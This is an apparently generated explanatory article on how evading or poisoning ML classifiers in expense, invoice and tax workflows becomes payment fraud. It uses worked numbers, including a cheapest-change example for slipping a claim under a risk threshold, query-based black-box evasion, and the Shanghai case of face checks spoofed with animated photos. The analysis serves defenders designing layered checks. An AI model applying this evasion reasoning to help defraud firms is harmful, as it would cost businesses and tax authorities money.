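# How an attack on a machine-learning component becomes business-process fraud

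## How a classifier comes to approve payments

Business-process fraud is the use of a firm's ordinary procedures, such as expense reimbursement, invoice payment or customer refunds, to obtain money that the firm does not owe. In the past, a person checked the paperwork and signed off on each payment. Many firms now let software sort the requests first and pay most of them without human review. The software usually contains a machine-learning model, so someone who can make the model misclassify a fraudulent request can get paid.

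Here, a claim is any request for payment or benefit that enters the workflow, such as an expense report, a supplier's invoice or a benefit application. A classifier is a trained model that sorts claims into classes, in this case "pay" and "send to a person". Automatic approval means that the firm pays a claim the model has classified as "pay" without a human decision.

### One dinner, from receipt to bank transfer

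An employee takes a guest to dinner and pays $150 with a personal card. The employee then photographs the receipt and uploads it to the firm's expense app with the note "dinner with client".

Software first turns the photograph into text, a step known as optical character recognition (OCR). Coupa, which sells spending software, says in its guide *Expense Fraud* (2025) that its product extracts the merchant's name, dates, amounts, tax details and payment method, then compares them with what the employee typed.

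The system uses these fields to build features, the measured properties that the model takes as input. Features might include the ratio of this bill to the employee's usual dinner bill, the number of days between the meal and the claim, and whether an earlier claim has the same merchant, date and total. An in-house system that Microsoft described in 2021 used the employee's spending history and the attributes of the report. Navan, a travel and expense company, also uses travel bookings. *How Smart Finance Teams Maximize Efficiency and Minimize Risk* (Long, 2026) gives the example of a dinner charged in Chicago on a day when the employee's travel records indicate Dallas.

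The model then combines the features into a risk score, using a formula fitted to past claims, typically ones that reviewers accepted or refused. Microsoft's current internal engine scores every expense report from 0 to 100, according to Collab365's *Microsoft uses AI risk scores to speed expense approvals for managers* (2026), a summary of the company's own case study. A score has no effect until somebody chooses a threshold. If the firm pays every claim that scores below 30, a score of 12 gets the dinner claim paid. At 45, the claim would go into a reviewer's queue, along with the reasons for the score if the product supplies them.

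Approval causes the accounting system to record a meal expense of $150 and a debt of $150 to the employee. A scheduled payment run collects all such debts into a file for the bank, and the bank transfers the money, although no one at the firm has looked at the receipt.

The employee supplied the photograph, the amount and the note, which were the model's only inputs. If the employee had used a company card, the firm would also have had the card issuer's transaction feed. This is an independent record, meaning evidence that the claimant did not supply and cannot edit. The feed would have confirmed the restaurant, the date and the total, but it would have contained nothing about the guest.

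### What the products approve in 2026

Ramp, an American seller of company cards and expense software, offers a reviewer called Policy Agent. It compares card purchases and reimbursements with the customer's written policy and recommends approving them, rejecting them or sending them to a human. According to Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, a customer can let it approve expenses on its own below a chosen amount (Ramp's example is $1,000), or for particular departments, merchants or categories. Customers with their own workflows decide where to turn it on, but it may already be on for new customers who keep the default workflows.

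A large share of spending gets no human review. Ramp's *How 1,000+ teams automated expense reviews* says reviewers need to look at only 10–15% of transactions, and Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* reports that early customers had about 85% fewer manual reviews, with more than 99% accuracy. Navan (2026) reported that its platform automatically approves 75% of transactions on average and flags the other 25% for human review.

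Expensify, another expense company, lets customers designate its RuleBot as the approver in a workflow. Expensify's *Automate Workflows with Agent Rules* also lists editing an expense among the bot's possible actions. On the same page, the company acknowledges that the rules "may occasionally behave unexpectedly". Several of these products use a language model as the approver, which opens further routes of attack, but errors and losses can be counted as they would be for any other classifier.

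Other sellers offer tools that leave approval to a person. SAP Concur announced one that highlights high-risk reports for a human approver. Microsoft sells both this kind of tool and the kind that approves automatically. Its 2025 notice to customers, *Dynamics 365 Project Operations*, announced a feature that flags some approvals for review and lets others go through automatically. Its newer Expense Agent reads receipts and prepares reports, but Microsoft states that the agent posts no transactions without human review and approval. *Introducing Expense Agent in Dynamics 365 Business Central* scheduled the agent for public preview from May 2026. Microsoft's own staff file nearly a million expense reports a year, and Collab365 reported that, as of July 2026, the company was still only planning to approve some low-risk cases automatically.

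Providers publish less about invoices. Microsoft offers "AI approvals" in Copilot Studio, its tool for building automated workflows. Cloud Wars, a trade publication, lists purchase orders, new suppliers and invoices among the suggested uses. The feature's existence is no evidence of how many invoices firms pay this way.

The percentages for expenses come from the sellers and count transactions, not dollars. They also mix two kinds of approval. A company-card purchase has usually gone through before any reviewer sees it, so approval settles whether the firm accepts the cost, whereas approving a reimbursement request sends new money out. The figures are therefore decent evidence that people now look at a minority of expenses, but they don't reliably show how much money firms pay out on a model's approval alone.

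Ramp doesn't define accuracy where it gives its 99% figure. Because the product compares expenses with a policy, the figure presumably measures agreement with the policy, or with reviewers applying it. A false expense claim can still comply fully with the policy.

### Valid claims and legitimate claims

Suppose the guest at the $150 dinner was the employee's brother. The restaurant exists, the receipt is real, the total is under the limit for client meals and the date is a working day. The claim is valid, meaning it passes every format and policy check the system can apply. A claim is legitimate if it is true and the firm owes the money. This one is not legitimate, because the firm owes nothing for a family dinner. If the guest had been a client and the employee had lost the receipt, the claim would have been legitimate but not valid.

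In the brother's case, only the word "client" in the note is false, and examining the photograph cannot reveal that. Automatic approval checks whether a claim is valid and uses the result as evidence that it is legitimate. This usually works because most people who submit a proper receipt did spend the money on the firm's business, but it is less reliable when a dishonest claimant can easily pass the same checks.

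Accountants had this problem long before machine learning, and their two standard answers rely on evidence from more than one party. One is segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or system may request, approve and pay the same item. Coupa recommends that different employees or departments review, approve and pay each reimbursement, so that a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague to get a false claim paid. Software complicates the rule when an approver can also edit the expense it approves, as Expensify's RuleBot can. A cautious finance department would not give one clerk both powers.

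Firms check invoices with a three-way match. Before paying, the firm compares its own purchase order, the record of what was delivered and the supplier's invoice. If a firm orders 100 chairs at $80 each and the warehouse counts only 90 on arrival, an invoice for all 100 comes to $8,000, but the delivered chairs come to $7,200. The firm holds the payment until somebody explains the difference. The check is strong because the supplier writes only one of the three documents. It is weaker when the same employee can create the order and confirm the delivery, or when the firm buys services such as consulting, where there may be no delivery for a warehouse to count.

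An expense claim, such as one for dinner with a client, has no purchase order or delivery receipt to check it against. The firm has only the claimant's account, perhaps a card record, and a model's estimate of whether the claim resembles past claims that turned out badly.

### The model and the system around it

The machine-learning system consists of the model, data capture, preprocessing, fixed rules, thresholds and the actions that the model's output triggers. In the dinner example, the model is one formula between the OCR software and the payment run. An attacker who wants $150 could target that formula, but exploiting a misread total, a gap in the duplicate check or a generous threshold would work just as well.

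Research on attacks has mostly studied the model alone. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 people who build machine-learning products at European start-ups and asked them to draw their systems and mark the threats. The interviewees often drew whole workflows, sometimes with several models in them. They also tended not to separate attacks on the model from ordinary security problems such as stolen keys. The interviews provided evidence of semi-automated fraud against systems in use. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common such fraud is, but looking at the whole workflow, as the practitioners did, suits payment systems better than studying the model alone.

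The two main ways to attack the model itself are evasion and poisoning. Evasion means getting an illegitimate input past a model already in use, by any method. One technical method is adversarial perturbation, in which the attacker computes or searches for a change that makes the model misclassify the input while the input still serves the attacker's purpose. Other methods, such as the dinner with the brother, require no knowledge of the model. Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that its later verdicts favour the attacker. Expense systems are exposed to poisoning when past decisions are used as training data.

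Evasion is possible because a model learns only an approximation of the line between good and bad inputs. According to the textbook chapter *Security and Privacy*, the model makes mistakes wherever the learned line departs from the real one, and attackers look for those places. Better training data narrows the gap but does not close it. The chapter concludes that developers cannot guarantee many security properties at the level of the model, and that some may be unrealistic altogether. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024) takes a security engineering approach and describes three roles a model can play in an attack. It can be an asset worth stealing, a control meant to stop the attacker, or a threat actor once an attacker can steer it. The classifier in an expense workflow is a control, so what matters in practice is how much gets past it.

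### An invented firm

A hypothetical firm receives 20,000 expense claims a month. Its classifier sends 3,000 to people for review, and the firm automatically pays the other 17,000. That is 85%, close to the top of the range that Ramp and Navan advertise. Of the 20,000 claims, 200 are illegitimate. The classifier stops 140 of these, and the firm pays the other 60, at $150 each.

| Claims per month | Paid automatically | Sent to a person | Total |
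|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 16,940 | 2,860 | 19,800 |
| Illegitimate | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 17,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 |

The 60 are false negatives, illegitimate claims that the model classed as "pay". They cost the firm $9,000 a month, or $108,000 a year. The 2,860 are false positives, legitimate claims that the model held back, which take up reviewers' time and try employees' patience. For simplicity, this example assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, so they refuse all 140 illegitimate claims in their queue and pay the rest. Real reviewers would do worse, because only about one in 21 of the claims they see is illegitimate, and people tend to check less carefully after finding nothing wrong twenty times in a row.

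A model can have a high accuracy figure and still approve many illegitimate claims. Here, 99.6% of the firm's automatic payments go to people who are owed the money, and a seller could truthfully advertise that figure. Yet the model has approved 30% of the illegitimate claims. Both figures are possible because only one in a hundred claims here is illegitimate.

The firm may still find $9,000 in losses acceptable. If a review takes three minutes, automatic approval saves 850 hours of work a month, worth $34,000 at $40 an hour. The manager could lower the threshold to catch more of the 60, but the model would then also hold back more legitimate claims, and the saving would shrink.

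The figures of 140 and 60 assume that claimants do not adapt to the model. The 30% chance of success does not apply to someone who has noticed which claims get paid and writes the next one accordingly, or to any friends that person tells.

### What a false claim is worth to the person who makes it

Whether anyone bothers to adapt depends on the return. The attacker's expected profit per claim is

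p[(1 − q)G − qF] − (1 − p)S − C

where the letters stand for the following:

- p is the chance that the claim passes and the firm pays it
- q is the chance that someone later exposes a paid claim
- G is the gain, the money the claim brings in
- F is the sanction after exposure, such as dismissal or prosecution, expressed in money
- S is the cost of being stopped before payment
- C is the cost of preparing the claim, which the attacker bears either way

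The term in square brackets is the value to the attacker of a claim that the firm has paid. The attacker keeps G with probability 1 − q, and with probability q has to return the money and also suffers F. The formula multiplies this value by the probability that the firm pays the claim, then subtracts the expected cost of failure and the cost of preparation.

At the invented firm, G is $150 and p averages 0.3 over the 200 illegitimate claims. The other values are illustrative guesses: q = 0.1, F = $500, S = $20, C = $5. A paid claim is then worth 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 500 = $85, and the expected profit per claim is 0.3 × 85 − 0.7 × 20 − 5 = $6.50. Few people would risk their job for that, and a real employee would probably put F far above $500. An attacker who doubles p to 0.6 can expect to earn $38 per claim, almost six times as much.

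In many workflows a stopped claim leads to a question, so S can be close to zero. Ramp's reviewers can request changes, and Expensify's RuleBot can ask the submitter for more information. A claimant who answers "sorry, wrong receipt" has lost almost nothing. If S is zero and everything else stays the same, the profit at p = 0.3 rises from $6.50 to $20.50, and the attacker can learn what the model rejects without losing money on each refusal. A higher chance of exposure after payment lowers the profit. If random audits raise q from 0.1 to 0.15 while S stays at $20, the same claim loses the attacker $3.25 on average, even though the classifier has not changed.

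## How one wrong approval travels through the rest of the process

Suppose the model gives the dinner with the employee's brother a score of 12, and the firm pays every claim that scores below 30. The software changes one field in the claim's record from "submitted" to "approved". From then on, the other programs in the workflow read that field instead of the receipt.

Replacing the score with a status discards information. A score is an estimate, and a claim that scores 29 came much closer to being sent for human review than one that scores 2, but both get the same status. Unless the firm also passes on the score, neither the accounting software nor a clerk who opens the record a week later can distinguish a borderline claim from an obvious one.

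| Step | What happens to the $150 | Assumption built into the step |
|---|---|---|
| Status change | The claim becomes "approved" | A score below 30 means that the firm owes the money |
| Ledger entry | The accounting system records a meal expense and a debt to the employee | The approver checked the business purpose |
| Payment run | The software adds the debt to a file for the bank | Every debt in the ledger is real and due |
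| Bank transfer | The bank pays the employee | The firm meant to authorise every line of the file |
| Client recharge | The firm adds the dinner to a client's bill | The dinner was part of that client's project |
| Tax return | The firm deducts the cost from its profit | Every meal in the ledger was a business meal |

Each assumption would be reasonable if an earlier step had established who the guest was, but none had. The payment file contains a name, an account number, an amount and a reference, so even a careful bank employee would find nothing wrong with it.

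The last two rows show how the loss can spread beyond the firm. Suppose 20 of the 60 illegitimate claims that the invented firm pays each month carry a client's project code. The firm then bills its clients $3,000 a month for meals that had nothing to do with them. Because the clients cover a third of the $9,000 in illegitimate claims each month, the firm's accounts look better and the fraud is harder to notice. If an auditor finds the claims after a year, the firm has to correct $36,000 of client bills, recover the money from its employees, and perhaps amend a tax return.

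*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains, covers this kind of outcome under "Impact", its heading for the harm at the end of an attack. According to the entry, business processes "can look fine" after an attacker has altered them.

### What two more checks are worth

Suppose the firm adds two checks between approval and the bank: software that looks for oddities in the ledger, and a clerk who goes through the payment file with the claims at hand. Tested separately, each misses half of all illegitimate claims. The model misses 30%. If the three make their mistakes independently, the share that gets past all of them is

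0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.075

or 7.5%. Of the 200 illegitimate claims a month, the model passes 60, the ledger software passes 30 of those and the clerk passes 15. The monthly loss falls from $9,000 to $2,250, which is a good return from two mediocre checks.

If both later checks accept whatever the model has approved, all 60 claims get through. That is 30% of the illegitimate claims, the same number as with the model alone.

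Multiplying the miss rates is correct only if each later 0.50 is that check's miss rate on the illegitimate claims that every earlier check has passed. Its miss rate on all illegitimate claims can be very different.

Real workflows probably fall between full independence and full deference. Let d be the share of approved claims that a later check lets through unexamined. The check misses all the illegitimate claims it skips and half of those it examines, so its miss rate on the claims that reach it is d + (1 − d)/2, or (1 + d)/2. If both later checks have the same d and skip claims independently, the share of illegitimate claims that gets through is 0.30 × ((1 + d)/2)². The last column uses that share as p in the profit formula from the previous section, with the other values unchanged.

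| Share of approved claims skipped (d) | Illegitimate claims that get through | Claims paid per month | Monthly loss | Attacker's expected profit per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5% | 15 | $2,250 | −$17.13 |
| 50% | 16.9% | about 34 | about $5,060 | −$7.28 |
| 80% | 24.3% | about 49 | $7,290 | $0.52 |
| 100% | 30% | 60 | $9,000 | $6.50 |

On these numbers, the average false claim loses the attacker money once each later check examines just over one approved claim in five. This result depends heavily on the guess that being stopped costs the attacker $20. If it costs nothing, the attacker can still expect a profit of $1.38 per claim, even with the three independent checks.

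Checks can also fail together when nobody skips anything. Suppose 120 of the 200 illegitimate claims are crude, such as the same receipt submitted twice, and 80 are careful, like the brother's dinner. The model stops all the crude claims and 20 of the careful ones, so it misses 60, or 30%. Each later check, tested on the full 200, misses 28 crude claims and 72 careful ones, or 50% in total, as before. But only careful claims get past the model, and each later check misses 90% of those. About 49 claims (60 × 0.9 × 0.9) therefore get through, the same number as if both checks had skipped four claims out of five.

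To find the problem, the firm would have to take claims that the model wrongly approved and count how many the later checks catch. Testing each check separately on a mixed sample would not have revealed it.

Checks can catch more fraud than they would if their misses were independent, provided they miss different cases. With three checks that miss 30%, 50% and 50% of fraudulent claims, anywhere from 0 to 30% can get through all three, depending on how much the misses overlap. A phone call to the client would do little against duplicate receipts but would quickly expose a "client dinner" that was really with the claimant's brother. As a second check, the call could be more useful than a better model that reads the same photograph.

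### Why checks fail together

Later checks often use the same data as the first one. If the OCR software reads a $15.00 receipt as $150, the risk model, the ledger and the payment file all use copies of that figure, so comparing them won't reveal the error. Comparing the figure with an independent record, if the firm has one, would reveal it.

People also have good reason to trust the system's approval. At the invented firm, only about one automatic payment in 283 is illegitimate, so a clerk who accepts every approval is almost always right. A clerk who holds up a payment has to explain the delay to the colleague waiting for the money, but can point to the system's approval if a false claim gets through.

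Firms often have a rule that automatically approved items skip a second review by a person. Reviewing all 17,000 approved claims would use up the $34,000 a month that automatic approval saves. If the reviewers caught half of the 60 illegitimate claims, they would stop only $4,500 of losses, so skipping the review is sensible for $150 dinners. With everything else unchanged, the review would pay for itself once the average false claim exceeded about $1,130, and many supplier invoices are far larger than that. A firm can therefore lose money by applying the same rule to invoices, even if they go through the same software as expense claims.

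Relying on an earlier approval can also undermine segregation of duties. The rule requires one system to approve a payment and another to make it, but if the paying system reads only the status field, the payment still depends on a single judgement.

### Faults in the code that joins the models

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) reports on a team at Microsoft that attacked machine-learning systems in its own organisation. The team had full access to the systems, which had millions of users. The weaknesses it found were often in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate did not remove these weaknesses.

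The team observed one fault in which a model failed to stop an invalid input and a second model acted on its output. The second model then had to process data outside the range it was built for. If an attacker had designed the input, they could gain control of the whole system. An input that was merely odd made the later models behave unpredictably, and their behaviour revealed information that could help an attacker search for a more effective input.

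An expense system could have the same fault. Suppose one model decides whether a photograph is a receipt, a second extracts the total and a third scores the claim. If the first approves a picture of something else, the second may still produce a number. The third will then score an amount that was never on a receipt, and the score will be meaningless however good the third model is.

MITRE records an example from 2019, when researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber tested Cylance's antivirus software. They discovered that the product contained a second model whose favourable verdict overrode the core model's. They gave malware some of the attributes of known good files, which led the second model to approve it and override the core model's verdict.

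The way a system combines verdicts can matter more than the quality of the models. Suppose two independent models miss 30% and 50% of illegitimate claims. If the firm pays only when both return "pay", 15% get through, or 30 of the 200. If either "pay" is enough, 65% get through (1 − 0.70 × 0.50), or 130 claims, which is worse than using either model alone. Few firms would choose the second arrangement deliberately, but exceptions can create it. A rule that pays all claims from a trusted merchant, whatever the risk score, overrides the model as Cylance's second model did.

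Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every software component and the model's parameters. The researchers therefore suggest that after several wrong inputs from a user, a system should stop processing that user's inputs and revealing its responses. In an expense workflow, three refused claims in a month might send all of that employee's later claims to a person. The attacker would then have something to lose from a refusal, which is not the case when the system only makes a polite request for a better receipt.

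The paper does not count the faults or name the products. Its evidence is the experience of one team with unusually good access, which shows that such faults occur in systems at scale but not how common they are.

### Facebook's four layers

Facebook designed its spam defence so that later checks did more than repeat the first. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes this defence as a funnel of four layers. One co-author worked at Meta, Facebook's owner.

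The automation layer checks for signs that a script is making the request. The access layer examines how the account got permission to post, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts. The activity layer compares the account's behaviour with that of normal users, including how fast it acts and who it interacts with. The application layer comes last and checks the content itself for forbidden material such as nudity or hate speech. Research papers on evading such systems typically study a content classifier like those in this last layer.

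A spammer has to get past all four layers and, when blocked, usually cannot tell which layer did it. Each layer may contain several models and hand-written rules. A separate component then chooses the response, which could be a ban, removal of the post, a puzzle to prove the user is human, or no action for now. The same post can therefore get different responses at different times, so an attacker learns little from any one of them.

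Facebook's layers also pass on doubt about an account. If an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, the system can reduce how often the account may act. The expense workflow loses this kind of information when a claim with a score of 29 is marked "approved". A firm could copy Facebook's approach fairly cheaply, for example by keeping the score in the record and holding borderline claims for a later payment run.

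Other parts of the design transfer less well. The employee who took a brother to dinner is a real person with a real account who submits claims at a normal pace, so the first three layers would find nothing. Apruzzese and colleagues expected most violations that reach the last layer to be small and to come from real users, which is also true of much expense fraud. The earlier layers would be more useful against an outsider who opens 50 supplier accounts and sends an invoice from each. Secrecy is also harder for an employer than for Facebook, because an honest employee whose $150 claim was rejected will want to know why.

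The paper doesn't report how much spam gets through, so it supports the logic of the design better than its success. Both it and the Microsoft work describe systems that predate products such as Ramp's Policy Agent, which use language models as approvers. Few studies at the time tested complete systems. Apruzzese and colleagues collected 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and only 20% included experiments on real machine-learning systems.

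In July 2026, MITRE added an entry to ATLAS on limiting the resources that an AI system can use. It recommends caps on retries, delegation and downstream spending across the whole workflow, because one request may set off several model calls or outside actions. The entry is mainly about runaway costs, but a spending cap would also limit the damage from a single wrong approval. Another July entry advises testers to repeat their attacks whenever a component of the system changes. This advice suits payment workflows, where a new exemption rule can undo a check that previously worked.

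### The Shanghai tax invoices

ATLAS also describes a fraud against a tax platform in Shanghai, in which one wrong verdict led to false documents on a very large scale (case 4 in the 2026 version). ATLAS labels this case an "incident", the term it uses for events in the world, while the Cylance case is an "exercise", the term for tests and demonstrations.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* relays a *Xinhua Daily Telegraph* report based on information from prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district. The prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. China's State Taxation Administration issues invoices and uses them to track payments and combat tax evasion. Official invoices are therefore valuable to firms that want to document costs they never had.

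The group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market. According to MITRE, it used the stolen identities to register accounts in the tax system. The platform's face check required signs of a live person, so the group used software to turn the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. A modified phone then supplied the video in place of the camera's picture. The system accepted the video, and the group's shell company, which had no real business, issued false invoices to its clients.

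A face check can establish, at best, that a particular person is in front of the camera, not that the person's company sells anything. Yet once the check had succeeded, the login was enough to let the shell company issue invoices. Any other checks the platform made did not stop the invoices, and none of these accounts describes them. The clients' bookkeepers then had invoices from the official system, which is the kind of document they are supposed to trust.

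A better face check would have stopped these videos, but a willing accomplice could still have registered the same shell company with a real face. The stolen faces probably helped most by putting other people's names on the accounts, which made the group harder to trace.

*虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (袁, 2021), a report in Shanghai's *Xinmin Evening News* on a press conference held by the Hongkou prosecutors, describes what appears to be the same case. In this version, the people who defeated the face check sold this service to the invoice fraudsters and to other customers who wanted to get into government, security, payment and consumer apps. They were held criminally liable for infringing citizens' personal information.

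The face check was apparently cheap to defeat. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reports that online services for defeating face checks charged 30 to 250 yuan, or about $5 to $38. That price is part of C, the preparation cost in the profit formula. The gain depended on everything the tax platform allowed a user to do after the check.

#### Was the $76 million stolen?

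Sources differ on whether 500 million yuan was the value of the false invoices or the amount the pair collected. The *South China Morning Post*, citing prosecutors, valued the invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. ID Tech, a trade publication, also described invoices worth as much as 500 million yuan. But Biometric Update, citing the *Morning Post*, reported that the pair "allegedly netted" that amount, and MITRE, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article, states that they managed to "fraudulently collect $77 million". The two dollar figures are probably the same 500 million yuan converted at slightly different exchange rates.

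The face-value reading is better, because the *Morning Post*'s account is closer to the prosecutors and Biometric Update's version has no other stated source. An invoice's face value is the amount written on it, and people who sell false invoices normally charge a small part of that amount. At a fee of 2%, for instance, invoices for 500 million yuan would bring in 10 million. The state would have lost 125 million yuan if buyers had used every invoice to overstate their costs and would otherwise have paid China's standard 25% corporate tax on the money. The fee and the use of the invoices are assumptions here, and none of these accounts gives the group's actual takings.

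What buyers could do with the invoices depends on their type. 袁 described them as ordinary value-added tax (VAT) invoices, which buyers in China generally cannot use to reclaim VAT but can use as evidence of a cost. *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* (Chen, 2023) reports a separate case in which the main culprit hacked into a system to inflate a company's oil inventories, then sold false VAT invoices to oil firms to help them claim back tax. The case involved more than 100 billion yuan. The entry point was different, but the buyers' tax claims again depended on an earlier false record.

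#### A similar trick for 15,996 yuan

A man in Nanjing also deceived a face check, but gained much less money. According to the OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025), he illegally bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan and was sentenced to four and a half years in prison.

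The Nanjing figure is stolen money and the Shanghai figure is the face value of documents, so they can't be compared as losses. But the two cases illustrate how much the consequences of a wrong approval depend on the permissions it grants. A successful login in Nanjing gave access to one person's account, while in Shanghai it let a company issue official documents that other firms could use in their own bookkeeping and tax returns.

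Face checks were still open to this kind of deception at the end of 2025. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reported on a new ATLAS case study of "know your customer" checks, which banks and similar firms use to verify the identity of new customers. Testers at iProov, a biometrics company, combined widely available face-swap tools with virtual camera software and passed a check under a false identity. Because they did this in a test environment and iProov has a commercial interest in the problem, the case is evidence that the method worked, but not of how often criminals succeed with it. A firm that relies on such a check should ask what a new account can do on its first day, before anyone has compared the account with an independent record.

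## Altering a claim to fool the classifier

The Shanghai group and the iProov testers each presented a false face to a face check. Computer scientists have more often studied adversarial perturbation, mostly of images. *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known example in which a classifier mistook a panda for a gibbon after the colour of a few pixels was changed slightly. An attacker can change the features of an expense claim in the same way, but claims are harder to alter than images, and a failed attempt has worse consequences for the attacker.

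### The cheapest change that works

Let x be the features of a claim, f(x) its risk score and t the threshold below which the firm pays. The attacker starts with a claim that scores t or more and looks for an altered version x′ that solves this problem:

minimise c(x, x′) subject to f(x′) < t and x′ ∈ A(x)

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of the change to the attacker, including any money given up. A(x) is the set of versions of the claim that the attacker can submit and that would still bring in money. It excludes a claim for $0, which would probably pass the classifier but pay nothing.

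Suppose the invented firm's model had only three features and added up points for each. Real models have many more features and rarely just add them up.

| Feature | Value | Points per unit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount in dollars | 150 | 0.2 | 30 |
| Days between meal and claim | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Other claims this month | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | | | 45 |

With a threshold of 30, this claim goes to a person. Each dollar the attacker gives up removes 0.2 points, so getting below 30 by lowering only the amount would cost a little over $75. Filing on the day of the dinner removes 10 points for free. The other claim is already in the firm's records, so the attacker can't remove its 5 points. The cheapest solution is to file that day and claim $124, which scores 29.8. With the illustrative values from the first section, a $124 claim that is certain to pass has an expected profit of 0.9 ×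 124 − 0.1 × 500 − 5 = $56.60. The original claim, which is certain to be stopped, would lose the attacker $25.

In image research, the attacker usually has to keep the mathematical distance between the original and altered pictures small so that a person sees no difference. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) argues that this makes little sense for records made up of separate fields. It asks whether anyone would notice a payment changing from $200 to $201, or the sender's device changing from an Android phone to an iPhone. Whether anyone would notice may not matter, because an attacker who gets a $2,000 fraud past the detector has no reason to care that it looks nothing like the original $200 one.

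They therefore measure changes by what they cost the attacker, for example in dollars. One of their attackers has a fixed budget for each fraud. Another goes ahead only if the gain g exceeds the cost by some margin m, so it will spend at most g − m. An alteration that costs $200 isn't worth making for a $150 dinner, but it could well be for a $2,000 invoice. In their experiments, defences that gave every record equal importance could leave a model weaker against attackers who valued some records more than others. The defender needs only a safe lower estimate of the attacker's costs.

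### How the attacker finds the change

An attacker who has the model can calculate what to change, as in the three-feature example. For a neural network, the usual tool is the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each input value changes slightly. The attacker changes the values slightly in the direction that helps most, recalculates the gradient and repeats. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran one such attack, counting each input submitted to the model as a query. The attack needed about seven queries on average against an ordinary image classifier and about 21 against a model trained to resist these attacks.

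Few outsiders would have the model, however. Eykholt and colleagues criticised a published attack on software for detecting improper access to hospital records. The attack assumed that a doctor or nurse had the detection model and knew much of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues estimated that a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would observe 140 accesses in a week, out of about 82,000. Someone in the IT department might know enough, but could probably bypass the model. Similarly, an employee who can open the files of an expense system's model may also be able to change a claim's status to "approved".

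An attacker who lacks access to the model can train a substitute on similar records, find a change that fools the substitute, and submit the altered claim to the real system. This sometimes works because models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Searching on the substitute causes no refusals by the real system, but the attacker needs a suitable set of past claims, preferably with the firm's decisions. Banks and employers rarely publish such data.

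The remaining method is to submit an input, see the verdict, adjust the input and try again. The attacker needs neither the model nor the data, but may need many attempts. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) reports that the first attack of this kind on images needed more than 100,000 queries to find small changes reliably. Later methods reduced the number by a factor of 10 to 1,000. An employee who files ten claims a month would need ten months to make even 100 queries.

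### What a claimant cannot edit

An attacker can change each of a photograph's thousands of pixels independently, but an expense claim has perhaps a dozen fields, and many depend on each other. The date must be real, and the currency must be on the system's list. If a receipt shows $120 for food, $10 for tax and a $20 tip, nobody can change the total without also changing one of those lines. Even the $124 solution above may fail, because the receipt still shows $150 and the software may compare it with the claim.

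Software that ignores these rules produces invalid data. When Cartella and colleagues applied three standard attack methods to loan applications without enforcing such rules, up to 87% of the values one method generated were impossible, such as a negative count or a yes-or-no field set to neither.

Other features draw on past records. A claimant can choose tonight's restaurant but cannot change what last year's dinners cost, so the claimant only partly controls the ratio of this bill to the usual bill. The attacker also cannot see some features. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the number of recent frauds at a payment terminal, which neither customers nor fraudsters would normally know.

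Even if the attacker finds feature values that would pass, somebody still has to produce a document that has them. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formalizes this difficulty. It distinguishes the feature space, which contains the numbers the model receives, from the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs or, in this case, receipts. Software can turn a receipt into numbers, but there is generally no procedure for turning a chosen set of numbers back into a receipt.

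Suppose the attacker wants to change the features from x to x + δ and alters the receipt accordingly. The features of the new receipt will be

x + δ + η

where η stands for side effects, the extra changes that come with making the document realistic. Moving the date forward by nine days reduces the delay before filing, but the new date may fall on a Sunday or on a day when the employee was in another city. It may also disagree with the card issuer's feed. Side effects can raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance.

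Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for a workable alteration. The attacker must be able to make it, the altered object must still do its job, the object must look genuine to a person who inspects it, and the alteration must survive any processing of the input before it reaches the model. Many small changes to a photographed receipt would fail the last condition. If the software compresses the picture and the OCR step still reads "$150", the later models receive the same number as before.

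They also proved that an attack on the real object can exist only if there is a successful attack on the features. The reverse holds if the attacker can alter the object to produce any permitted feature values. Images meet this condition because the attacker can set each pixel separately, but receipts don't. A defender can use the first result. If no permitted combination of features gets a $5,000 invoice from a new supplier below the threshold, no forged document will either, as long as the software extracts the features correctly.

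Attackers can sometimes overcome the difficulty of building a real object. Using a collection of 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones. The altered apps evaded both a leading malware detector and a hardened version of it, and each took a few minutes to make on average. A program can still work with extra code in it, but anything added to a receipt has to agree with the total, the date and the merchant.

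### Bank transfers

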